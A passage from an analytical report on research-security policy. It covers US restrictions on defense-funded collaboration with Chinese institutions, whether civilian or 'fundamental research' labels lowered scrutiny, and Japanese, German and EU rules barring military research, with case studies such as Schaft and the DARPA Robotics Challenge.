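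The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, proposed going further with his SAFE Research Act, which would have denied federal science funding to projects led by anyone who had worked with a listed type of "hostile" foreign institution in the previous five years. The House included it in its defense bill for fiscal 2026, but the Senate left it out of its version. Section 215 of the final act contains a narrower limit on collaboration with certain academic institutions, and an assistant secretary can waive that limit case by case.

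The department then went further than the statute required. In January 2026 its research chief, Emil Michael, ordered tighter restrictions and more annual security reviews, according to AIP's *The Week of Jan. 12*. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations*, he also promised a damage assessment of selected cases from the committee's reports.

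In March the department issued a new version of the table its reviewers use to judge proposals. Department of War (2026) names 13 lists of prohibited entities, up from four the year before, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*. The department may no longer fund fundamental research at a university if the work involves collaborating with anyone on these lists or using their equipment. The equipment rule could matter for cases like an Army-funded paper on hydrogen production, for which researchers at MIT and Peking University used supercomputers developed by a Chinese military university.

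In August the Department of War ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign partnerships (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Pentagon pushes 'zero tolerance' audit on foreign university partnerships*). They had until 31 August to report back, and their eligibility for future federal research money depended on it. The order gave them two weeks' notice, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships 'damaging for both'*, which counted 130 institutions on the Section 1286 list, 88 of them in mainland China. By 19 October the audits had ended more than 80 collaborations, according to a House Select Committee on the CCP press release (*Moolenaar*, 2026). Moolenaar was by then asking Congress to pass another bill, the SIRA Act, to bar all federal research money from supporting work with listed entities.

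Civilian agencies are also moving to restrict joint research with China. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reported in July that the foundation would replace case-by-case approval of such projects with a full ban. In August, China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) described academics' alarm at a proposed rule that could sharply restrict federally funded research with China. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in the matter, but a broader rule would be consistent with the other changes.

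The new rules might not have stopped the Texas and Arizona State paper. The Navy could not now fund a proposal that included work with Beihang, because Beihang is on the Entity List, but the department counts only collaboration that the proposal identifies. A professor could win a grant for swarm planning and start writing with a Beihang colleague a year later, and that collaboration would not count. The joint paper would show up in the professor's next application, where it would require steps to reduce the risk but wouldn't be grounds for rejection. An audit like the one in August could catch it sooner.

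None of these changes lets an official read a paper before publication. The department still uses the 1985 directive's definition of fundamental research. The directive allows restrictions set by statute, and Congress has used that exception. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm that advises universities, thinks the old approach may be narrowing when a project or partner looks risky. So far, officials have restricted whom researchers may work with but not their freedom to publish.

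### Did the "fundamental" label lower scrutiny?

In *From Ph.D. to PLA*, a companion report on Chinese students, the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote that the label makes research "more easily exploitable", not harmless.

Nobody had described the Navy's swarm grant, which has the word "Attack" in its title, as rescue work or farming, so a humanitarian label can't have lowered scrutiny. Its status as fundamental research, however, removed safeguards that would otherwise have applied. The "1" in the award number, N00014-22-1-2703, marks it as a grant, so the disclosure clause didn't apply. If the Navy had bought the same work under a contract with the clause and no written determination, the professors would have needed approval to send a draft to Beihang, and the export exclusion would have been in doubt.

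The work received less scrutiny because of a policy choice to leave open research unrestricted, not because it was presented as civilian. Openly military work can receive the same treatment, and the officials who made the award knew its military purpose. The committee mainly objects to that policy. It argues that the risk rises when the Defense Department pays, because the department funds research to help soldiers. But a swarm algorithm is just as useful to Beihang if the National Science Foundation paid for it, which is a reason to consider the partner and the subject before the sponsor.

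Labeling a project fundamental research now also subjects it to the department's foreign-ties reviews and the 2026 bans, which apply specifically to that category. The bans depend on who the partner is, whatever the project's purpose, so they would stop a joint project with Beihang on earthquake robots as well as one on drone swarms.

The committee found that Chinese defense laboratories often leave the words "national defense" out of their English names, which makes them look civilian. One laboratory for metal powders, whose staff co-authored a paper funded by a Navy program in 2024, has the words in its Chinese name but not in its English one. The English on a sign at Xidian University's radar laboratory also omits them. The committee believes the omission is deliberate.

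An American reviewer who reads only English could mistake such a laboratory for an ordinary materials institute. Since 2023, a known military tie has been a reason to require or recommend precautions, so a civilian name could have kept a reviewer from asking for them. The official lists might not have helped, because the Section 1286 list included only six defense-designated laboratories when the committee reported, although an Air Force institute had identified dozens. The committee doesn't identify an official who approved a project because of a misleading name, so the effect is likely but not proven.

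Reviewers could also have missed the ties for routine administrative reasons. The committee learned that Defense Department offices didn't share their assessments of the same applicant with each other, and that some research security staff couldn't see their own office's grant files. Officials aimed to check only about 20% of awards after making them.

### What papers tell their readers

When officials do not restrict publication, the remaining check is what scholars expect of one another. The best evidence on how authors describe sensitive uses comes from computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, published in Nature in 2025, Kalluri and colleagues analyzed three decades of conference papers and the patents that cite them, more than 40,000 documents in all. Most enabled the targeting of human bodies or body parts.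 The number of papers linked to later surveillance patents was about five times as high in the 2010s as in the 1990s.

Kalluri and colleagues also found wording that hides this. Authors often call people "objects" or include them in a general category of things to detect, so a paper can present a method for following pedestrians without mentioning people. This finding is more relevant here than the fivefold rise because it shows that a technical description can hide a use without any humanitarian story. Some of the rise must reflect the growth of the field, and a patent doesn't prove that anyone built the product. The study is also about surveillance and doesn't measure how defense-funded authors describe military uses.

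In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring authors to disclose their funding and discuss the broader impact of their work. A year later it moved the impact question into a checklist, where authors can answer that it doesn't apply. ICML, another leading conference, later required an impact statement but supplied a sentence authors could use to say they saw nothing that needed highlighting. Under rules like these, readers would learn that the Navy funded a paper on robot swarms, but the authors could meet the impact requirement without mentioning the Navy's purpose.

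No known count like Kalluri's covers robotics papers, and the examples here are too few to show whether such papers usually state their military purpose. The OFFSET papers did so openly, though one began with search and rescue, while the Markov paper's title suggests pure mathematics.

Researchers could take a year of papers from the main robotics conferences, pick those with Defense Department award numbers, and compare the uses described in them with the purposes in the award records. Missing grant numbers would hinder this work, as they did the House committee's.

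## Universities and funders that bar military research: Japan, Germany and the European Union

Most of the American rules in the earlier cases depend on contract terms, contact with human subjects or limits on publication, which a civilian description seldom changes. Many Japanese and German universities instead have rules that depend on who pays for the research or what it is for. The European Union's main research program funds only research for civil applications. If describing research as civilian weakens oversight anywhere, it should do so under rules like these, because the description can directly affect whether they apply.

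### Two roboticists leave the University of Tokyo

Japanese scientists adopted their restrictions out of remorse for having helped their government in the Second World War. The Science Council of Japan, the public body that represents the country's researchers, declared in 1950 that they would never do research for war. It renewed the pledge in 1967 after news came out that the US military had helped the Physical Society of Japan pay for a conference, according to The Japan Times (2017).

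The University of Tokyo had its own ban, which its presidents issued in statements to the university council. Japan Press Weekly's *Japanese universities dragged into military research* (2015), from a left-wing news service, reports that the university banned military research "without exception" and warned staff and students that a joint project could draw them into such work without their knowledge.

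Junichi Urata and Yuto Nakanishi had built humanoid robots for years in the University of Tokyo's JSK Robotics Laboratory. In 2010 they and their colleagues reported a compact, liquid-cooled motor that could deliver high power without overheating. They put the motors into a pair of robot legs, and Urata demonstrated the machine's balance by kicking it repeatedly. When DARPA sought foreign entrants to its Robotics Challenge, the two wanted to form a team, but as University of Tokyo researchers they could not take money from a military agency, IEEE Spectrum reported. They resigned and founded a company, Schaft. Japanese investors were reluctant to fund it, but the chief financial officer, Takashi Kato, eventually got money from a start-up incubator and an investment company.

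In this case the university applied its rule, and the researchers left. DARPA's contest, prompted by a disaster in Japan, was for robots that could work in wrecked buildings. This sympathetic purpose made no difference because the rule depended on the funder, so the university would have treated a contest for robot infantry the same way.

The ban did not keep the university's research out of the contest, however. Schaft's robot, S-One, seems to have used the legs and motors its founders had developed in the laboratory. IEEE Spectrum pieced this history together from research papers, old interviews and its own guesses, because the company had stopped talking to reporters. It is unclear from the account whether the university turned the two men down or they assumed it would.

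### Google refuses the money

Google approached Schaft in mid-2013 and bought it before the DARPA Robotics Challenge trials that December, which Schaft's robot S-One won easily. A rumor soon spread that Google wanted no financial ties to the US military and would pull the team out. In March 2014 Schaft moved to the self-funded track and gave up the $1 million that DARPA offered each of the top eight teams. IEEE Spectrum's *SCHAFT Staying in DARPA Robotics Challenge, More Teams Joining DRC Finals* reports that DARPA could then give $500,000 each to two lower-placed teams, THOR and ViGIR. Gill Pratt, who ran the contest, welcomed the decision because it let DARPA expand the field, according to Live Science's *Google-Owned Company Rejects Military Funds for Robotics Contest*.

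Three months later Schaft withdrew altogether to commercialize its technology. Robohub's *DARPA announces new challenges, teams, and research goals for the DRC's finale* (2014) described this as unsurprising, since Google's executives had said the company did not plan to become a military contractor. Google did not publicly explain the refusal, so the motive is an inference.

Two men had left a university to take DARPA's money, and within about two years their company was turning it down. A university rule caused the first refusal and a corporate decision caused the second, and neither depended on whether the robot was for disaster relief. In 2016 Schaft showed one more two-legged robot, which could carry 60 kilograms. Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced in November 2018 that it would close Schaft after failing to find a buyer. The source for these later events is *Schaft* (2021),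 on the enthusiast's website sonny-dreams.

### A narrower ban

In December 2014 the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Information Science and Technology, to which the JSK laboratory belongs, revised the research guidelines that all its students must read before they start research. The revised guidelines bar highly confidential research for military purposes whose results stay unpublished. They also state that much research has both military and peaceful uses, and rely on each researcher's good sense to proceed with that in mind.

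Two national newspapers reported that the university had lifted its ban on military research. The president, Junichi Hamada, responded in a statement on 16 January 2015 that the ban remained one of the university's most important principles. But he acknowledged that the meaning of "military research" was vague, since some people would allow defensive work and others thought it could not be distinguished from offensive work. He wanted the university to discuss dual-use cases one by one, starting from the principle that results must be open.

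Taken literally, the new guideline covers only work that is both military and secret. A roboticist who wanted DARPA money for a rescue robot and was free to publish everything could fairly argue that it didn't apply. Openness had become the main test, much as it is for "fundamental research" in the United States, and this change makes military money far easier to accept than any humanitarian wording could. Satoru Ikeuchi, a retired Nagoya University professor, told Japan Press Weekly that the university should simply promise never to do any military research.

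According to the guideline's preface, the revision was meant to bring the text into line with two university-wide ethics documents. There is no evidence that the contest prompted the revision.

### Back to the contest with Japanese money

Japan's government had meanwhile decided to sponsor teams for the 2015 finals through NEDO, a civilian agency for energy and industrial technology. DARPA (2015) lists five Japanese teams among those that qualified, though Japan Press Weekly counted only four Japanese groups at the event. The University of Tokyo was part of four of the five teams on DARPA's list. One of these, NEDO-JSK, came from the laboratory that Urata and Nakanishi had left. The team's engineers, Kakiuchi, Kojima and colleagues (2015), describe a new humanoid that used water-cooled motor drivers from the laboratory's recent research.

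The laboratory entered the same Pentagon contest about three years after two of its researchers had resigned to enter it. The tasks and the Pentagon's interest in the results were much the same, and only the source of the team's money had changed. A rule about funders keeps a university from depending on a military sponsor but does little to control who benefits from the research.

The norm still delayed Japanese teams' decision to enter the contest, because they worried that people would think they were helping American military research, according to *Japanese robots aren't much help in disasters* (Nakajima and Funakoshi, 2015), a report for the Yomiuri Shimbun newspaper. The best Japanese team finished tenth. The winners, from KAIST in South Korea, had been rebuilding their robot since the preliminary rounds a year and a half earlier. NEDO's chairman, Kazuo Furukawa, said the Japanese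 had done their best despite poor preparation. An engineering professor who watched the contest blamed unreliable robots that broke when they fell, so the late start probably only partly explains the result.

The disaster label did not reassure everyone in Japan. Japan Press Weekly's *Two-thirds of Japanese researchers oppose military-university cooperation* (2015) put "disaster-response" in quotation marks and cited the contest as an example of universities drifting toward the military. It also reported a survey in which 64% of researchers opposed joining projects funded by the Japanese or American defense authorities. The article gives no sample size, and researchers with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

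### The defense ministry's own fund

In 2015 Japan's defense ministry began funding university research directly for the first time, through the National Security Technology Research Promotion program. In its leaflet for fiscal 2025, the ministry describes the program's subject as basic research on "advanced civilian technology" and its aim as finding promising technology early and securing Japan's technological superiority. The ministry excludes purely academic research that only seeks truth. It promises that outside experts will choose the projects, that its staff will not interfere with their content, and that researchers may publish freely.

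Here the sponsor itself frames the research as civilian, and does so unusually thoroughly. In the grant calls that Widder and colleagues studied, American officials called their work basic research but seldom called the technology civilian. The ministry is open about its purpose, though. In the 2026 call for proposals, officials write that they chose the themes because they expected them to help future defense research, and that they also expect the fields to develop in the civilian sector.

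The Science Council of Japan's *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017) reaffirmed the council's pledges of 1950 and 1967 and criticized the defense ministry's research fund on two grounds. The ministry selected projects likely to be useful for future defense equipment, and its own officials, rather than outside experts, oversaw the research. The council wanted more money for civilian research instead. It asked every university to set up a process for reviewing the aims, methods and possible applications of proposals that might serve military research, but it did not tell universities to refuse the fund's money.

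Universities responded differently. The table draws on slides by RECNA (2021), a nuclear disarmament center at Nagasaki University, and on the Tokyo Institute of Technology's policy.

| Institution | Rule | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Hosei University, 2017 | No applications to the fund for the time being; the executive board decides on any offer of military money | Funder |
| Nagasaki University, 2017 | No contracts under the fund; no joint research meant to contribute to the military | Funder and purpose |
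| Kyoto University, 2018 | No military research that threatens peace and human welfare; a standing committee decides doubtful cases | Purpose |
| Tokyo Institute of Technology, 2019 | No research paid for by defense bodies in Japan or abroad, with an exception | Funder, then the nature of the work |

Describing a project as civilian would not have helped an applicant at Hosei, where the ministry's involvement was enough to rule out an application. It could matter at Kyoto, where a committee decides what counts as military.

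Under the Tokyo Institute of Technology's exception, describing a project as civilian could formally help it qualify for defense money. The money had to come as a grant rather than as payment for commissioned work, and a review committee had to be satisfied that the research was clearly basic or, if applied, clearly civilian in purpose, and that the freedom to do and publish it was permanently secure. An engineer could therefore be allowed defense money for a robot that searches rubble but not for a scouting robot. The committee also had to rule on any research that was extremely likely to find military use, whoever paid for it. It is unclear from the policy how the committee applied either test.

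The fund now fits such an exception better. Until 2025 the ministry paid only for commissioned research. It then added grants for researchers' own projects, and in 2026 it added medicine and medical engineering to its themes. Universities with rules like this one could now accept projects they would have had to refuse before. The ministry may have made both changes for other reasons.

A review can also approve a project over strong objections. In December 2021, a group of researchers asked Utsunomiya University to cancel a project under the fund, and the university replied that it saw no need. In *Academic Research for Defense*, Nishiyama (2021) recounts the exchange from a newspaper report and argues that Japanese academics take "military" to mean "war".

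### Japan in 2026

Universities now seek the ministry's money much more than they did. The budgets below through 2025 come from the ministry's overview of the fund. The 2026 budget and the overall totals come from the Japanese news agency Kyodo, whose figures Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet, relayed. The university application figures come from China News Service (2026), which cites a British defense publication.

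| Fiscal year | Budget | All applications | From universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ¥11.2 billion | About 100 | 28 |
| 2024 | ¥10.4 billion | 203 | 44 |
| 2025 | ¥11.4 billion | 340 | 123 |
| 2026 | ¥12.9 billion | 560 | 291 |

The budget grew by about 15% over these years while university applications grew tenfold, so the larger budget cannot explain the rise in applications. The big budget increase came in 2017, from ¥600 million to ¥11 billion, just as the Science Council was objecting, and most universities did not apply.

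The ministry announced the 2026 awards on 20 October. Universities lead 30 of the 47 projects, up from 20 the year before, and 11 universities won for the first time, including Nagoya, Osaka and Keio. Medicine, a theme for the first time, took 11 awards, more than any other theme. Fourteen of the 47 are grants of the new type. Other themes include controlling several unmanned vehicles at once and navigating without outside signals. The winners include a Gifu University project on light, strong carbon-fiber materials for drones.

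In an editorial on 28 October 2026, *Akahata*, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, accused the ministry of deceiving researchers by stressing that the fund also supports civilian work, without mentioning the terms on which the state can use the results. Researchers must license their results to the state free of charge if it asks, and according to *Akahata*, they can't stop American agencies or foreign arms companies from using them. The editorial adds that the education ministry could pay for the work if it were really civilian.

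The objection to the license is fair, but the license is an ordinary one, much like the US government's under the Bayh-Dole Act. It also doesn't conflict with the promise of free publication, because a researcher can publish a paper about a material that the military then uses. The charge of deception is weaker, because the call for applications states the fund's purpose and every applicant knows that the defense ministry runs it.

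Money is probably the main reason for the change. China News Service reports that the government has cut its operating subsidies to the national universities by more than 10%, while a weak yen has made materials more expensive. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities 'cautiously commit' to defence research* (2026) also cites financial pressure, along with geopolitical instability. Attitudes have also softened. Misato Matsuoka, an academic at Teikyo University, told the South China Morning Post that the Science Council had taken a more balanced view of dual-use technology since 2022, according to Vesti (2026), another Russian state outlet. A ministry official credited the ministry's own promotion of the fund for the change.

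Chinese and Russian state media have an interest in depicting Japan as rearming, but their figures agree with each other and with *Akahata*'s. Globe (2026), a Chinese magazine, reports that since 2020 the ministry has had a second program, for "bridging" research, that moves promising results, including the fund's, toward equipment development. A university can review a proposal as basic research and may have no say in the separate program where the military work then begins.

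It is unclear whether the civilian description got projects through Japanese universities' reviews. The popularity of the medical theme suggests that it attracts researchers who would avoid a theme about weapons, but a researcher who proposes medical work has not simply renamed a military project. University committee records would show how much the labels mattered, but they are not public.

### German civil clauses

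The occupying powers imposed the first German civil clause, a ban on military research, on the Technical University of Berlin when it started work in 1946. They did so because its predecessor had contributed to the V-2 rockets that Germany fired at London and Antwerp. The university's senate reaffirmed the ban in 1991. The nuclear research center at Karlsruhe got a clause in 1956, after the Allies pressed the West German government to keep the center's work peaceful.

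Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025) report in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* that more than 70 German universities and research institutions now have civil clauses. The collection comes from a forum of scientists who want to keep the clauses. Its contributors write that most clauses came out of long debates among researchers, students and staff, and that students at Frankfurt also voted. The Academy of Media Arts in Cologne has had a clause since 2024.

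Whether a ban applies usually depends on a project's purpose, but enforcement depends heavily on the university. Some clauses are part of the laws that govern universities, while others are voluntary declarations with less legal weight. Germany's main research funder, the DFG, and its national academy, the Leopoldina, run a joint committee on security-relevant research, which recommends that each institution have an ethics commission to advise scientists. A commission that only advises can't veto a project, and it normally learns the project's purpose from the scientists themselves.

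Sonja Brentjes, one of the contributors, writes that the joint committee's reports condemn projects carried out openly with the arms industry but accept military research on systems that clear land mines and other debris of war. The committee could therefore accept a demining robot but reject another military robot. This humanitarian exception is sensible, but it has the same dual-use difficulty as the US Army's demining budget.

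### Darmstadt and Tokyo in the same contest

The DARPA Robotics Challenge allows a rare comparison of the Japanese and German kinds of rule. The Technical University of Darmstadt adopted a civil clause in 2012 that committed it to peaceful goals and civilian purposes, but its researchers then took part in the Pentagon's contest without having to resign. Darmstadt had its own team, Hector, at the 2015 finals and also belonged to Team ViGIR with an American company and two American universities. ViGIR was one of the two teams that gained $500,000 from DARPA when Schaft gave up its share.

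DARPA's announcements don't show how ViGIR divided its money, so Darmstadt's share may have been small. Still, Darmstadt's researchers could join a DARPA-funded team, while Tokyo's could not. Tokyo's rule applied because DARPA is a military funder, whereas Darmstadt's clause depended on the purpose of the research, which DARPA had described as disaster relief.

Darmstadt's clause would have been a serious obstacle if DARPA had announced a contest for robot infantry with the same doors, valves and stairs. The civilian framing therefore plausibly determined whether a safeguard applied, which was rarely true in the American cases. That framing was largely accurate, but a clause about a project's purpose doesn't require anyone to ask about the sponsor's purpose. Evidence that the university considered that question is missing.

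CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, enforces a similar commitment more strictly. Its founding convention says the organization will have no concern with "work for military requirements". John Ellis, a physicist who has taken part in its talks with foreign institutes, recalls two that ended when CERN learned that the institute worked on military lasers or ballistic missiles. The institutes' civilian proposals did not help them, because CERN considered the rest of their work. CERN does collaborate with institutes that separate their military and civilian groups, but only with the people on the civilian side. Ellis names no institutions, and he admits that CERN can't easily monitor what thousands of visiting scientists do elsewhere.

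### The argument for dropping the clauses

German politicians and advisers have turned against the separation of civilian and military research since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 the government's expert commission on research and innovation recommended rethinking the separation and ending it where appropriate, so that each side could benefit from the other's discoveries. The research ministry proposed funding incentives for cooperation between the two sides the same year. At DESY, a large physics laboratory in Hamburg, the directors asked whether the restriction to peaceful research was still appropriate, and opponents started a petition.

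A clause that forbids a professor to accept a lawful defense project may infringe Article 5 of Germany's Basic Law, which protects the freedom of research. The joint committee has raised this doubt, relying on a paper by a young legal scholar. It also considers such clauses inadequate for the wider dual-use problem, since research with an entirely civilian purpose can produce dangerous knowledge.

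Bavaria went furthest, with a 2024 state law that presses universities to cooperate with the armed forces and prohibits civil clauses. At the federal level, the 2025 coalition agreement commits the new government to removing obstacles to dual-use research and civil-military cooperation. Its list of technologies to promote for the armed forces includes unmanned systems, some of them capable of combat. The agreement isn't a law, but it reverses the research ministry's 2020 declaration that it supported only civil research.

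FONAS, an association of German-speaking scientists who work on disarmament, defended the clauses in a February 2025 statement. It argued that funding dual-use technology deliberately creates gray areas that make it harder for researchers to choose purely civilian work. Without a clause, it said, each scientist must make the ethical decision alone, at a time when grants and careers increasingly favor military subjects. FONAS also warned that security rules could exclude foreign researchers and make Germany less attractive to them. It called on universities to take a clear stand and strengthen the clauses.

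The argument about individual scientists is the most persuasive, because a doctoral student who objects to a project is in a much stronger position if the university has already promised not to do such work. The argument about gray areas is also sound, but it applies to the clauses themselves, since a rule based on a project's purpose gives people a reason to state an acceptable one. The Darmstadt case suggests that a university can have such a clause and still receive military funding.

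Opponents of the clauses reasonably argue that a democracy facing a military threat may want its engineers to help. Their freedom-of-research argument is harder to assess, because defenders reply that a scientist who can only find defense money isn't free either. Dropping the clauses should remove both a check on military research and an incentive to present it as civilian. A Bavarian university, for example, no longer needs to find a civilian purpose for a drone project before accepting it.

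### The European Union's civil-only rule

Horizon Europe, the European Union's civilian research program, is included here only as a comparison. The concern is that a civilian funder might end up paying for military technology, the reverse of the American concern. The 2021 regulation governing the program requires its research to have an "exclusive focus on civil applications". The previous program, Horizon 2020, had the same requirement.

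The European Commission's reviewers check the objectives that applicants state in their proposals and their answers to questions about ethics and possible misuse. The Commission applies the rule to the aim of the research, so a project may develop technology that soldiers could also use, and may even include a military partner, as long as its own focus is clearly civil. Much of the evidence for that focus is therefore the applicant's own description. Similarly, a sentence in an American defense contract can take a drone off the US Munitions List.

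ROBORDER, a Horizon 2020 project, aimed to patrol borders with swarms of robots that fly, drive and swim. Border policing counts as civil security, so the project could meet the program's civil-only rule, although critics objected that armies could use such swarms too. A reviewer who accepted the stated purpose had no obvious reason to reject the project, but the program could not have funded the same team to guard a front line.

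European money also supported disaster robots in DARPA's contest. Robohub reported in 2014 that the EU planned to sponsor teams for the finals. The Italian team WALK-MAN qualified with a robot from an EU-funded project of the same name. Both a civilian funder and a military one could accept the humanitarian purpose without changing their rules.

Some disputes concern the research partners more than the purpose of the research. Agustín Sabio-Vera, who wrote the section on Spain in Altmann and colleagues' collection, describes protests over Spanish universities' part in EU-funded projects with Israel Aerospace Industries, a defense company. He cites press investigations that found that money from Horizon Europe, and from the separate European Defence Fund, had in some cases benefited companies whose technology was reportedly in use in Gaza. A civil-only rule for each project can't prevent this,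 because a company that does civil research on one project keeps its weapons business. Since December 2024, the Catholic University of Louvain, in Belgium, has tried to address this by reviewing all its international partnerships, including EU-funded ones. It reportedly stops those that combine dual-use potential with a partner in a country it considers problematic, currently Iran, Israel and Russia.

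EU officials are now more inclined to relax the rule than to tighten it. In January 2024 the Commission published a white paper on supporting dual-use research, which has both civil and military aims. The German Rectors' Conference, which represents the country's universities, criticized the idea because money set aside for civilian research might go to military projects. In March 2025 the Commission said in its rearmament plan that the European Innovation Council, the part of Horizon Europe that backs new companies, and a planned fund for growing technology firms would invest in dual-use technology.

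Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, has already been through such a change. From the 1990s its regulations effectively kept government money for military research out of civil institutions. A minister relaxed them in 2018 to allow anything except the development of offensive weapons, and the government has loosened them further since. Under the 2018 rule, researchers no longer had to show that a project was civilian, but they still had to show that it was defensive. Hamada's statement in Tokyo had listed this among the distinctions that some people thought impossible to draw.
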